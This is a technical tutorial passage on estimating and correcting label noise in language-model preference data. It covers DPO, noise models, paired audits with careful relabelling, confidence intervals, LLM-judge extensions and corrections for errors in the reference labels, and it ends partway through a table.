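# Using a small clean reference set to estimate and correct noise in preference data

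## Preference data, label noise and the role of a clean reference set

Developers of language models usually end training with a stage that uses preference data to steer the model towards answers people prefer. To create this data, an annotator, either a person or another language model, reads a prompt with two candidate answers and labels one as better. The prompt, the answers and the label form a preference pair, and public datasets hold tens or hundreds of thousands of these pairs.

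Some preference labels mark the worse answer as the better one. People tire or misread, and a language model acting as judge may favour a long answer that contains errors. Relabelling everything would cost too much, so one remedy is to carefully relabel a small number of pairs as a reference set. A practitioner uses this set to measure and correct the errors in the noisy pool, the much larger set that the model trains on. This remedy assumes there is an oracle, meaning a source of the truth about the labels or about how often they are wrong. Careful annotators usually fill that role.

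### How a model learns from preference pairs

Write $x$ for a prompt and $y_1$, $y_2$ for two answers to it. The Bradley–Terry model, the standard account of such comparisons, supposes that every answer has a hidden quality score $r^*(x,y)$ and that $y_1$ beats $y_2$ with probability

$$P^*(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r^*(x,y_1) - r^*(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Only the difference between the scores matters. Equal scores give 50%, a lead of 1.39 gives 80%, and a lead of 3 gives 95%.

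A reward model is a network $r_\phi$ trained to approximate the hidden score. Training adjusts its parameters $\phi$ to make the recorded labels as probable as possible, by minimising the average of $-\log \sigma(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l))$, where $y_w$ is the answer labelled as better and $y_l$ is the other one. A reinforcement learning algorithm then trains the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. The whole pipeline is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

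Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the separate reward model and trains the language model on the pairs themselves. The reward of an answer now comes from the language model's own probabilities, and the loss compares the rewards of the two answers:

$$\hat r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\hat r(x,y_w) - \hat r(x,y_l)\big)\Big].$$

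Here $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over pairs from the dataset $\mathcal{D}$, and $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the probability of answer $y$ under the model being trained, which has parameters $\theta$. The term $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$ is the same probability under the starting model, a frozen copy from before preference training. The positive number $\beta$ controls how strongly training keeps the model close to the starting model. The expression inside the logarithm is the Bradley–Terry formula again, with scores computed from the language model itself.

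Liang, Chen and colleagues (2024) point out in *ROPO* that the way DPO weights pairs is a weakness when labels are noisy. In each update, a pair has weight $\sigma(\hat r(x,y_l) - \hat r(x,y_w))$, which is large when the model ranks the answers against the label. This focuses training on pairs the model still gets wrong if the labels are correct, but it also gives flipped labels a large weight when the model ranks the answers correctly. For example, if the model scores the truly better answer 2 points higher, a correct label has weight 0.12 and a flipped one 0.88, about seven times as much.

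### Three models of the noise

In the simplest model, every label has the same probability ε of being the reverse of the true one, whatever the prompt and answers. Experimenters like this global noise rate because it is easy to simulate. *PLC-DPO* (2026) swaps the preferred and rejected answers in UltraFeedback, a dataset labeled by a language model, at rates of 0, 5, 10, 20 and 30%. These are rates of added noise, since the experiment treats the original labels as correct. If 10% of the original labels were already wrong and the new flips were independent of those errors, adding 20% noise would bring the total to 26%.

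In a direction-dependent model, μ is the probability that a true label of 1 appears as 0, and ν is the probability that a true 0 appears as 1. Distinguishing the two rates matters most for feedback on single answers, which *CleanRM* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) studies. A satisfied user often doesn't bother to click "like", while a dissatisfied user rarely clicks it, so μ may far exceed ν. For pairs, Liang and colleagues argue that the two rates are equal, because the choice of which answer to call $y_1$ is arbitrary and swapping the names turns one kind of error into the other. This argument holds only if the order carries no information. If annotators favour longer answers, they err more often when the shorter one is better, and swapping the names doesn't remove that bias.

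A sample-wise noise rate depends on the prompt and the answers. *CleanRM* gives the example of a request to move an appointment to 10 AM, where one answer does so and the other writes 2 PM. Almost nobody will label that pair wrongly. In another example, one answer gives practical help and the other gives comfort, and annotators disagree about which is better. Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024), in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, simulate a version of this noise in which the chance of a wrong label is $\sigma(-\Delta/\gamma)$, where Δ is the gap in true reward and γ scales the noise. Labels are then almost random when the two rewards are close and rarely wrong when the gap is large.

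This last formula is Bradley–Terry with a temperature, which shows that the word "noise" is ambiguous. Under Bradley–Terry with $P^* = 0.8$, one label in five goes to the lower-scoring answer even when every label is recorded correctly. Gao and colleagues count those labels as noise because they take the ranking by reward as the truth. In their theorem about DPO, Liang and colleagues treat the same labels as part of the clean distribution and count only additional flips as noise. The same data can therefore have a noise rate of 20% under the first definition and zero under the second.

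### What uniform flips do to the signal

Take the definition in which flips come on top. The better answer wins the recorded label in two ways: the unflipped label favours it and stays, or favours its rival and flips. So the recorded win probability is

$$P_\varepsilon = (1-\varepsilon)P^* + \varepsilon(1-P^*), \qquad\text{that is,}\qquad P_\varepsilon - \tfrac12 = (1-2\varepsilon)\left(P^*-\tfrac12\right).$$

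As long as ε is below 50%, the factor $1-2\varepsilon$ is positive and the better answer is still preferred on average, but by a smaller margin. Liang and colleagues prove that a model that minimises the DPO loss on noisy data learns $P_\varepsilon$ instead of $P^*$.

Suppose the better answer wins 80% of clean comparisons and each label is flipped with probability ε = 20%. The better answer's recorded win rate is then 68%, so its lead over a tie falls from 30 percentage points to 18, and the gap in Bradley–Terry scores falls from 1.39 to 0.75. The variance of each label also rises from 0.16 to 0.22. Over 100 independent comparisons, this raises the standard deviation of the vote count from 4 to 4.7. Identifying the winner with the same certainty as with clean labels would take nearly four times as many noisy labels. At ε = 40%, the recorded win rate is 56%, and it would take almost 40 times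 as many.

A practitioner who sees only the 68% cannot determine the true rate, because a true rate of 80% with 20% of labels flipped gives the same result as a true rate of 68% with no flips. Distinguishing between the two requires outside knowledge.

An average flip rate below 50% is guaranteed to preserve the ranking of answers only if the flips are uniform. Suppose the rate is 5% on four fifths of the pairs and 80% on the rest. The average is still 20%, but in the noisier fifth, an answer that should win 80% of the time wins only 32% of the time. Collecting more labels with the same noise would only reinforce the wrong ranking.

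### Early experiments on the harm

To test how label noise affects a trained model, Gao and colleagues treated the rankings of an oracle as correct. The oracle was an 11-billion-parameter reward model trained on each dataset's labels. A 770-million-parameter language model wrote eight answers per prompt for two tasks, summarising Reddit posts and continuing helpful dialogues. The researchers paired the answers, corrupted the oracle's labels at rates up to 50%, and trained a model on them with DPO. They measured how often the oracle preferred the trained model's answer to one from the starting model.

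Below 30% noise, adding ten percentage points of noise lowered the win rate by less than ten points. Above 40%, the same increase lowered it by 20 to 30 points. This steeper decline fits the arithmetic above, since only a fifth of the original lead is left at 40% noise. The trained model still won more than half the comparisons at 45% noise, and fell below half only when the labels were completely random.

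Two later papers, *ROPO* and *Robust Preference Optimization* (Cao, Xu and colleagues, 2025), repeat the finding that a ten-point rise in noise can lower the win rate by 30 points, but omit that this happened at the far end of the range. Gao and colleagues also found that, at equal rates, the three kinds of noise they tried did similar harm. None of the three consistently favoured a particular kind of answer, such as longer ones, so the result is weak evidence about annotators who share a bias.

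Noise seems to have had a milder effect in a newer experiment. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) trained reward models from Llama-3.1-8B on HelpSteer2, a dataset of graded ratings, and accuracy declined gradually under random label noise. A systematic shift of the ratings had little effect, with average accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, staying between 0.808 and 0.846, compared with 0.843 without noise. However, these reward model scores don't translate directly into win rates for a language model trained on noisy pairs.

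### How noisy real preference data are

Papers on this subject often open by stating that 20–40% of preference pairs are noisy. Liang and colleagues cite several works for this figure, including Gao and colleagues. Cao and colleagues also cite Gao and colleagues, along with a 2013 paper on learning from noisy labels that predates language-model preference data. Gao and colleagues collected the rates from earlier work. The table groups these rates by who or what produced the labels.

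| Labels from | Rates listed by Gao and colleagues | What the rate most plausibly measures |
|---|---|---|
| People | MT-Bench 19–37% | Disagreement between human judges |
| AI judges | MT-Bench 15–34%; TL;DR 22%; Chatbot Arena 22–36%; Anthropic HH about 28–30%; Meta's helpfulness and safety data about 41% | Disagreement between the AI judge and human labels |
| Reward models | TL;DR 21–27%; SHP 26%; WebGPT 35%; Meta's helpfulness and safety data 36–37% | Human labels that the model failed to predict |

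Only the MT-Bench range in the top row concerns labels from people. Gao and colleagues take it from Zheng and colleagues (2023) and define noise as disagreement with a ground truth, such as the preferences of domain experts. But they don't name the ground truth for any entry, so the right-hand column is inferred from how such figures normally arise. If those inferences are right, none of the entries is an established rate of wrong human labels. When a reward model disagrees with 35% of the WebGPT labels, for example, the model may be wrong, and many of the answers may be close to ties.

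If annotators' errors are independent, the rate at which they disagree also overstates each one's error rate. Two annotators who each err with probability $e$ disagree with probability $2e(1-e)$, so disagreement of 19–37% would correspond to individual error rates of roughly 11–25%. If annotators tend to make the same mistakes, their error rates would be higher than this, because shared mistakes don't produce disagreement.

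Other published figures measure different things. *Peering Through Preferences* (2023) found that feedback from rating answers individually can contradict feedback from ranking them in up to 60% of cases. In *Wait, that's not an option* (2024), three annotators checked 50 filtered examples from HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless dialogues, and found that more than 40% of the preferred answers were factually incorrect, though an incorrect answer can still be the better of two. In *Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback through Provably Robust Model Alignment*, Fujisawa, Adachi and Osborne (2025) repeat a claim from earlier papers that over 25% of the feedback in HH-RLHF is "inconsistent".

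The closest thing to a count of errors comes from Yeh, Wang and colleagues (2024) in *Challenges and Future Directions of Data-Centric AI Alignment*. Three members of their laboratory relabelled 160 random pairs from HH-RLHF, half from the helpful part and half from the harmless part, and could mark both responses as good or both as bad. The majority reversed the original label on 25% of the pairs and called both responses bad on another 25%. Excluding pairs where the majority picked no winner raises the noise rate by eight points or more, to at least a third. The sample is small, so the 25% reversal rate has a sampling error of about seven points either way. The three annotators also agreed only moderately, with a Fleiss's kappa of 0.46, where 1 is perfect agreement, and some of their reversals are surely matters of taste.

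In *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) estimated label noise in five datasets with Cleanlab, a tool that uses a model's predictions to flag doubtful labels. It flagged 1.4% of PKU-SafeRLHF, 3.6% of HelpSteer, 6.1% of UltraFeedback, 39% of HH-RLHF and 48% of SHP. Nobody has checked these flags, and a weak predictor will flag many correct labels. The HH-RLHF count covers 321,600 samples, about twice the 161,000 training pairs that Gao and colleagues report for their Anthropic data. That suggests Cleanlab was run on single answers rather than pairs, which would make even correct labels hard to predict.

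*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives 5–20% as the range that covers most real annotation noise, which overlaps with the research papers' 20–40% only at the 20% endpoint. Some direct evidence supports a reversal rate of about a quarter for HH-RLHF. For most other datasets, the evidence is too indirect to give practitioners a number, so they have to measure the noise in the pool they are using.

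### What a reference set is for

A reference set can supply that measurement, because comparing its careful labels with the pool's own labels for the same pairs gives an estimate of ε. A practitioner can put the estimate into a corrected loss that on average matches the loss on clean labels. The careful labels also show how often a detector is right when it flags a pair as bad. Where noise varies from pair to pair, the set can be used to train a second model that predicts a noise rate or a weight for each pair. Pan and colleagues do this in *CleanRM*, arguing that noisy feedback alone generally cannot identify the rate for each sample. Reference pairs held out of training can settle choices such as how much data to drop. Without them the check is indirect. For example, Yeh and Li (2025), in *Clean First, Align Later*, compared 13 cleaning methods by training models on the cleaned data and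 having other models score their quality. Fujisawa and colleagues estimate the share of flipped labels without clean data, but only by assuming that the trained model can match the true preference distribution exactly and that it then assigns flipped pairs very low probability.

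## Drawing the reference set and estimating the noise rate

The most direct way to measure the noise in a pool is to relabel part of it. In a paired audit, a practitioner draws a random sample of pairs from the pool and asks careful annotators to label them again. The estimate of the noise rate ε is the share of sampled pairs whose old and new labels disagree. This treats the new labels as true, so any errors in them distort the estimate.

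### Running a paired audit

The sample has to be random. An auditor who looks for suspicious pairs will overestimate the pool's error rate, and one who takes the first few hundred rows may get a single topic or a single annotator's work. *CleanRM* (Pan et al.) suggests targeted expert auditing as a practical source of clean labels. Targeting helps find errors, but it gives a biased estimate of the noise rate unless the auditor knows each pair's chance of selection and weights the results accordingly.

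Pools often contain several pairs with the same prompt. For example, *Provably Robust DPO* (Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan, 2024) built six pairs from the four film reviews that a model wrote for each opening. Such pairs share answers, so their errors may be correlated, and a sample with many pairs from few prompts carries less information than a sample of the same size from many prompts.

Annotators should not see the old label, because it may sway them. *HelpSteer2* (2024) reports that agreement between annotators on helpfulness rose from 0.465 to 0.706 after at least two people had reviewed each annotation, measured by weighted kappa, which penalises large disagreements more than small ones. Kappa would rise whether reviewers corrected the existing labels or simply deferred to them.

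The order of the answers should be random too. Preference datasets usually store the preferred answer first, so showing answers in the stored order would reveal the old label. Position can also affect the verdict. Jha (2026), in *Whose Gold?*, had three open-weight language models judge pairs from MultiPref, a public preference dataset, in both orders. Swapping the answers reversed the verdict on 24–45% of the pairs. *SurveyLens* (2026), which used human experts, randomised the order separately for each comparison. A model judge is cheap enough to run in both orders, and a practitioner can treat contradictory verdicts as no decision.

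The annotation form should also allow "tie". If two answers are equally good, a forced choice is random and contradicts the old label about half the time. With 60 true ties among 400 audited pairs, forced choices would add about 30 spurious disagreements, raising the disagreement rate by 7.5 percentage points. However, some annotators choose "tie" more readily than others. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), a study of aesthetic judgments, individual tie rates ranged from 0 to 25.7%, and annotators with higher rates tended to agree less with the consensus. Written instructions on what counts as a tie should reduce this variation.

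The auditor also needs to decide in advance how to count ties. Suppose that, out of 400 pairs, the careful labels reverse the old label on 80 and are ties on another 60. The noise rate is 20% if ties count as correct labels, about 24% if the auditor drops them, and 27.5% if each counts as half an error. The cleanest choice is to drop the ties and report their share separately, because ε is the probability that a label is the reverse of the true one, and a tied pair has no true winner.

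Finally, the practitioner splits the reference set at random into parts for estimating the noise rate, tuning the correction and testing the result. A setting chosen because it did well on certain pairs will look better on those pairs than it really is. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, observes that systems using language models as judges rarely keep the data for adjusting the judge separate from the data for validating it. A team that wants 400 pairs for estimation and 300 each for tuning and testing would have to relabel 1,000. The practitioner should keep pairs with the same prompt in the same part and remove all reference pairs from the training pool.

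### Who supplies the careful labels

Careful labels can come from experts, several ordinary annotators per pair, or language models that judge each pair independently. Recent figures on their cost and agreement come from quite different tasks. *GDPval* (2025) had professionals compare work products from their own occupations, while Jha analysed chat answers that both crowdworkers and screened experts had labelled. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) contains 40,476 human-labelled pairs. More than half are in coding, science or languages other than English, and specialists labelled those pairs.

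| Source of labels | Cost | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | More than an hour per comparison (*GDPval*) | 71% between experts (*GDPval*); 50% between two experts, with ties as a separate label (Jha) |
| Repeated human annotation | The cost of one label times the number of annotators | Weighted kappa of 0.890 (*HelpSteer3-Preference*) |
| LLM judges | 49–122 minutes per model for 2,500 pairs in both orders on one workstation (Jha) | 66% with experts (*GDPval*); 43–47% with the expert majority and 47–54% with the crowd majority (Jha) |

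At the *GDPval* pace, one expert would need more than 400 hours to label 400 pairs. Chat answers should take much less time, since *GDPval* graders also had to read reference files. A single expert label is a weak standard. If every comparison had a winner and the experts erred independently, 71% agreement would mean that each was wrong about 18% of the time, close to the noise rate that many audits are meant to measure. Under the same assumptions, a majority vote of three experts would be wrong about 8% of the time, but would require three times as many labels.

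Repeated annotation works best with an odd number of annotators. MultiPref has two experts and two crowdworkers per pair, so a rule is needed when either group splits. Jha tried several rules and found that the groups chose opposite winners on 2.5% to 29.8% of pairs, depending on the rule. On the 2,885 pairs where each group was unanimous, they chose opposite winners 9.2% of the time. An audit could therefore report a noise rate of around 9% just because its annotators came from a different population than the original ones.

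The kappa of 0.890 is unusually high. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) reports 0.268 for a dataset with four annotations per pair and 0.389 for HelpSteer2's preference pairs. Quality control probably explains part of the gap, as it did within HelpSteer2, so a high kappa in a finished dataset is weak evidence of how well two people would agree in a new audit.

Raters agree far more often when they have something concrete to check. In *MKA* (2026), a benchmark of professional tasks, human raters applied pass/fail criteria such as computed values and required fields, and any two of them agreed 99.8% of the time. An automated rater agreed with them 96.2% of the time. A team that audits pairs about arithmetic or code can often test the answers instead of relying on opinion, which makes careful labels cheaper and more reliable.

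LLM judges are the only source in the table that could cover a whole pool. At Jha's speeds, one workstation would take 33 to 81 hours to judge 100,000 pairs in both orders. But agreement among several judges is weaker evidence than it looks, because judges can share a bias. All three of Jha's models agreed more often with the crowd than with the experts, by 4 to 7 percentage points. This risk is greatest when a language model also produced the pool's labels, since errors it shares with the judges don't show up as disagreements. Verdicts can also depend on the answer format. When Jha changed only the format of one model's answer, the model repeated its verdict on just 47% of 500 pairs. It is therefore safer to use judges to extend a human audit than to replace one.

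### From disagreements to a noise rate

Suppose a practitioner audits 400 pairs from a pool of 100,000, and the careful label contradicts the old one on 80 of them. The estimated noise rate $\hat\varepsilon$ is 20%. To show how far chance could have moved this figure, Arawjo recommends the Wilson interval for a single proportion in small samples. With $m$ audited pairs, its 95% limits are

$$\frac{\hat\varepsilon + \dfrac{z^2}{2m} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat\varepsilon(1-\hat\varepsilon)}{m}+\dfrac{z^2}{4m^2}}}{1+\dfrac{z^2}{m}}, \qquad z = 1.96.$$

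The more familiar interval, $\hat\varepsilon \pm z\sqrt{\hat\varepsilon(1-\hat\varepsilon)/m}$, has zero width if the audit finds no disagreements. With no disagreements in 50 pairs, the Wilson interval still includes noise rates up to 7%. Arawjo also advises against bootstrap intervals, which come from recomputing the estimate on resampled data, because they were nearly always too narrow in simulations with fewer than 100 items.

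| Audited pairs | Disagreements | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 3 | 7–45% |
| 50 | 10 | 11–33% |
| 400 | 80 | 16–24% |
| 1,600 | 320 | 18–22% |

Halving the width of the interval takes about four times as many labels. Pool size hardly matters when the audit covers only a small part of the pool, so 400 pairs give about the same precision even for a pool of ten million. Arawjo's software reports no statistics for fewer than 15 labels, and the first row shows that even 15 are of little use here.

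The width matters because uniform flips shrink the preference signal by a factor of $1-2\varepsilon$, which a correction has to undo. After an audit of 400 pairs, this factor could plausibly lie anywhere between 0.52 and 0.67. After an audit of 50, it could lie between 0.34 and 0.78, so the correction could require multiplying the signal by anything from about 1.3 to about 3.

An auditor can also use a paired audit to check whether the noise is uniform. In the earlier example of uneven noise, 5% of the labels are wrong in four fifths of the pairs and 80% in the rest. An audit of 400 pairs would find about 16 disagreements among the 320 from the larger group and 64 among the 80 from the smaller one. The total is again 80, an overall rate of 20% that looks harmless, but the interval for the smaller group alone is 70–87%. The auditor would see this only by separating out the right group, such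 as pairs where the shorter answer is better. Smaller differences are easy to miss, since 16 disagreements among 80 pairs give an interval of 13–30%.

### Estimating the rate from a separate clean set

Sometimes the clean pairs don't come from the pool and have no old labels. A team may have written new prompts and asked experts to compare the answers. The team then can't compare old and clean labels pair by pair, but it can use a classifier to connect the two datasets. The classifier can be any model that predicts which of two answers is better, including a reward model.

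Let $a$ be the classifier's accuracy on the clean pairs and $b$ its accuracy on labels from the noisy pool. The classifier matches a noisy label when it is right and the label is intact, or when it is wrong and the label is flipped. If its errors are independent of the flips,

$$b = a(1-\varepsilon) + (1-a)\varepsilon = a - \varepsilon(2a-1), \qquad\text{so}\qquad \varepsilon = \frac{a-b}{2a-1}.$$

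With $a = 0.85$ and $b = 0.71$, the noise rate is 0.14/0.70, or 20%. Accuracy drops by only 14 points because some flips make the classifier's errors count as correct.

The practitioner has to measure $b$ on noisy pairs that the classifier did not train on. A large network can memorise its training labels, including the wrong ones, which would push $b$ towards 100% and the estimated noise rate below zero. The clean pairs should also resemble the pool in topic and difficulty, because otherwise a gap between $a$ and $b$ may only mean that one set is harder.

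The assumption most likely to fail is that the classifier's errors are independent of the label flips. In the example, the classifier is wrong on 15% of pairs and 20% of the labels are flipped, so under independence both happen on 3% of pairs. If both happen on 6% instead, perhaps because annotators and the classifier both favor longer answers, the classifier's accuracy on the noisy labels rises to 77%, and the formula gives a noise rate of 11% instead of 20%. Pairs that are hard to judge have the same effect even without a shared bias, because both people and models make more mistakes on them. The estimate is therefore more likely to be too low than too high.

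If independence holds, the margin of error in the example is about 3.3 percentage points with 400 clean pairs and 10,000 held-out noisy ones, slightly less than the 3.9 points for a paired audit of 400 pairs. If the classifier is right only 65% of the time, the margin grows to about 10 points, because the formula divides by $2a-1$, which falls from 0.70 to 0.30.

### Gold Loss Correction

Researchers estimated label noise from trusted examples well before preference data became common. Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues (2018), in *Using Trusted Data to Train Deep Networks*, proposed Gold Loss Correction for classification into $K$ classes. Its core is a matrix $C$ whose entry $C_{ij}$ is the probability that an example of true class $i$ has the label $j$. They train a classifier on the noisy data to predict the noisy label $\tilde y$ from the input $x$. They then average its predicted probabilities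 $\hat p$ over $A_i$, the set of trusted examples whose true class is $i$:

$$\hat C_{ij} = \frac{1}{|A_i|}\sum_{x\in A_i}\hat p(\tilde y = j \mid x).$$

Like the two-accuracy formula, this needs no old labels for the trusted examples. It assumes that, given the input, the noisy label does not depend on the true one. Hendrycks and colleagues consider this reasonable because annotators usually don't know the true label, and they prove that it holds whenever the input fully determines the true class. Preference pairs in random order have only two classes, with equal error rates, so the matrix reduces to the single number ε.

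The experiments covered images and text, with trusted examples making up 5–25% of the data. The task closest to judging preference pairs was classifying film reviews as positive or negative, where 5% comes to about 390 trusted reviews. When labels flipped to the opposite class, the correction cut the average error from 50.2% to 24.9%. That average covers flip rates from 0 to 100%, including cases where most labels are wrong and training without trusted data is bound to fail. In a milder version, which is more like preference pools, corrupted labels became random and at most half were wrong. There, the correction reduced the error only from 27.5% to 24.2%.

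Gold Loss Correction also depends on the classifier predicting the noisy labels well, which is hard for preferences. Suppose a classifier can identify the better answer in 70% of pairs and can only guess in the other 30%. With 20% of labels flipped, a well-calibrated classifier of this kind would give the better answer a probability of 80% in the first group and 50% in the second. Its accuracy is 85% on clean labels and 71% on noisy ones, so the two-accuracy formula correctly gives a noise rate of 20%. Gold Loss Correction averages the probability of the wrong label, which is 20% in the first group and 50% in the second. The result is 29%, nine points too high, because it counts the classifier's uncertainty about the second group as label noise.

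Hendrycks and colleagues also tried using the classifier's actual errors on the trusted examples instead of the probabilities, but this did worse on average in every dataset they report. For the classifier just described, this method would give 15%, the classifier's error rate on clean pairs.

### Extending an audit with an LLM judge

After auditing 400 of 100,000 pairs, a practitioner can run an LLM judge on the other 99,600 and count how often it disagrees with their labels, but the judge also makes mistakes. Prediction-powered inference (PPI) uses the audited pairs to measure those mistakes and subtract their average effect. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) analyses the method for yes-or-no outcomes, such as whether a label is wrong.

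Let $\hat Y = 1$ if the judge contradicts the old label and 0 otherwise, and let $Y$ be the same for the careful label. Write $J_{\text{pool}}$ for the average of $\hat Y$ over the pairs that only the judge has seen, and $J_{\text{audit}}$ for its average over the audited pairs. The average of $Y$ over the audited pairs is the audit's own estimate, $\hat\varepsilon$. The PPI estimate is then

$$\hat\varepsilon_{\text{PPI}} = J_{\text{pool}} - \big(J_{\text{audit}} - \hat\varepsilon\big).$$

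Suppose the judge contradicts 30% of the labels in the unaudited part of the pool. Among the 400 audited pairs, it contradicts 64 of the 80 wrong labels and 60 of the 320 correct ones. That makes 124 contradictions, or 31%, when only 20% of the labels are wrong, so the judge overstates the noise rate by 11 points. Subtracting 11 points from 30% gives an estimated noise rate of 19% for the unaudited part. The judge picks the right answer in 81% of the audited pairs but still overstates the noise rate, because correct labels are so much more common that it wrongly contradicts 60 of them and misses only 16 wrong ones.

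PPI is unbiased however poor the judge is, but a poor judge adds variance. A refinement called PPI++ therefore gives the judge a weight λ:

$$\hat\varepsilon_{\lambda} = \hat\varepsilon + \lambda\big(J_{\text{pool}} - J_{\text{audit}}\big).$$

Setting λ = 0 leaves the audit estimate unadjusted, and λ = 1 gives ordinary PPI. When the pool is much larger than the audit, the best λ is roughly the covariance of $Y$ and $\hat Y$ divided by the variance of $\hat Y$, which is 0.46 here.

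An older alternative is the Rogan–Gladen estimator, published in 1978, which researchers use to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. It uses the rates at which the judge correctly identifies wrong labels (80% in this example) and correct labels (81%). The two-accuracy formula is the special case in which both rates equal $a$. The table compares the methods on the same invented counts.

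| Method | Estimated noise rate | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| Audit alone | 20.0% | ±3.9 points |
| Judge alone | 30.0% | ±0.3 points |
| Rogan–Gladen | 18.4% | ±6.3 points |
| PPI | 19.0% | ±4.1 points |
| PPI++ | 19.5% | ±3.3 points |

The judge alone gives the worst estimate, with by far the narrowest margin of error. Ordinary PPI is slightly less precise than the audit it builds on, so only PPI++ justifies the extra computation. Chen and colleagues prove that in large samples PPI always has a smaller variance than Rogan–Gladen, and that for yes-or-no outcomes no method can be more precise than PPI++ with the best weight without further assumptions.

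The gain depends on $\rho^2$, the squared correlation between the judge's verdicts $\hat Y$ and the careful verdicts $Y$. When the pool is large, Arawjo's formula amounts to multiplying the number of human labels by $1/(1-\rho^2)$. In the example, $\rho^2$ is 0.28, so 400 careful labels used with the judge are equivalent to about 555 without it. Arawjo suggests using a judge when $\rho^2$ is at least 0.4 and rejecting it below 0.2, so this judge is borderline.

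Both forms of PPI require the audited pairs to be a random sample of the pool. If the auditor had checked only pairs where the judge contradicted the label, 64 of every 124 labels would have been wrong, suggesting a noise rate of 52%. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) offers an estimator that stays unbiased when the human-labelled data differ from the rest, under an assumption about the judge that the paper calls mild. The paper also shows how to narrow the interval by choosing how many truly correct and truly incorrect responses to include in the human-labelled set. The estimator could help with an unrepresentative reference set, but for a fresh audit, random sampling is simpler and needs no assumption about the judge.

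### Tuning the rate by cross-validation

Some practitioners treat the noise rate as a setting to tune instead of measuring it. They train a model with each of several assumed rates ε′ and keep the one that does best on held-out pairs. Cross-validation repeats this with different parts of the data held out. Chowdhury and colleagues developed robust DPO, a version of DPO with a loss that corrects for uniform flips. Their theory assumes the noise rate ε is known, but they write that in practice they tune it through cross-validation.

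The robust DPO experiment on Anthropic's HH data, where the true noise rate is unknown, compared assumed rates (ε′) of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 and kept 0.1 because it gave the highest accuracy on part of the test set. *Perplexity-aware Correction for Robust Alignment with Noisy Preferences* (Kong, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes robust DPO as estimating the share of noisy pairs from clean validation data. But the labels used to choose ε′ for HH came from the dataset's own test set, so they may contain the same kinds of errors as the training labels.

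Accuracy is also a poor guide to the noise rate, even on clean labels. With enough data and a flexible enough model, the correction inverts the flip formula using the assumed rate, so the model learns the probability

$$P_{\varepsilon'} = \frac{P_\varepsilon-\varepsilon'}{1-2\varepsilon'},$$

provided this lies between 0 and 1. Take the earlier example of an answer that wins 80% of clean comparisons but only 68% of the recorded ones, because the noise rate is 20%. The table gives the probability the model would learn at each assumed rate, and the average log loss, $-\log P$ for the answer that won. Lower is better.

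| Assumed rate ε′ | Learned probability | Log loss on clean labels | Log loss on noisy labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.68 | 0.536 | 0.627 |
| 0.1 | 0.725 | 0.515 | 0.632 |
| 0.2 | 0.80 | 0.500 | 0.667 |
| 0.3 | 0.95 | 0.640 | 0.994 |

Every row ranks the same answer first, so accuracy is identical throughout. In a real experiment, any differences come from limited data and training time. The best ε′ is then the one that trains the best model under those conditions, and it needn't be close to the true noise rate. On HH, the best value was 0.1, the lowest Chowdhury and colleagues tried, while Yeh and colleagues found by relabelling that 25% of the labels were reversed.

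Log loss on clean labels is lowest at the true noise rate of 0.2, while log loss on noisy labels is lowest with no correction. But the clean labels have to vary as single judgments naturally do. If each label is a majority vote that nearly always goes to the better answer, the loss keeps falling as the learned probability approaches 1, and tuning will select too high a rate.

Tuning also takes a lot of compute, since each candidate rate needs its own training run, and full cross-validation needs even more runs. A practitioner who already has careful labels for a random sample of the pool can count the disagreements without training anything, then restrict any tuning to values inside the resulting interval.

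## When the reference labels are wrong or contested

In the running example, careful annotators contradicted 80 of 400 old labels, which gives a noise rate of 20% if every careful label is right. But careful annotators also make mistakes, and two competent people can prefer different answers without either being wrong. Those 80 disagreements could therefore come from a pool with no wrong labels or from one where 30% are wrong.

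### Independent mistakes

Let η be the reference error rate, the probability that a careful label is wrong, and suppose the careful annotators' mistakes are unrelated to the pool's. The old and new labels then differ whenever exactly one of them is wrong, so the disagreement rate is

$$d = \varepsilon(1-\eta) + \eta(1-\varepsilon), \qquad\text{which gives}\qquad \varepsilon = \frac{d-\eta}{1-2\eta}.$$

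With $d = 20\%$ and $\eta = 10\%$, the noise rate is 12.5%, so 50 of the 400 old labels are wrong. The careful annotators contradict 45 of these and agree with the other 5. They also wrongly contradict 35 of the 350 correct labels, so nearly half of the 80 disagreements are the annotators' own mistakes.

The result depends heavily on η. If a single expert with the 18% error rate inferred from *GDPval* had contradicted 20% of the labels, the estimated noise rate would be below 4%. If the majority vote of three experts, with an error rate of about 8%, had contradicted the same share, the estimate would be 14%. Dividing by $1-2\eta$ also widens the margin of error. Even if η is exactly 10%, the audit's interval of 16–24% for $d$ becomes 8–18% for ε. A negative result means that the estimate of η is too high, that the errors aren't independent, or that the sample is unrepresentative by chance.

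### Mistakes the reference shares with the pool

Let $q$ be the share of pairs on which both labels are wrong. The labels agree on those pairs, so the audit counts them as correct. Then

$$d = (\varepsilon-q)+(\eta-q), \qquad\text{so}\qquad \varepsilon = d-\eta+2q.$$

The table applies this to the 80 disagreements, with the careful annotators wrong on 40 of the 400 pairs.

| Reference errors that repeat a pool error | Wrong labels in the pool sample | Noise rate ε |
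|---|---|---|
| 0 of 40 | 40 | 10% |
| 5 of 40 (independent errors) | 50 | 12.5% |
| 20 of 40 | 80 | 20% |
| 40 of 40 | 120 | 30% |

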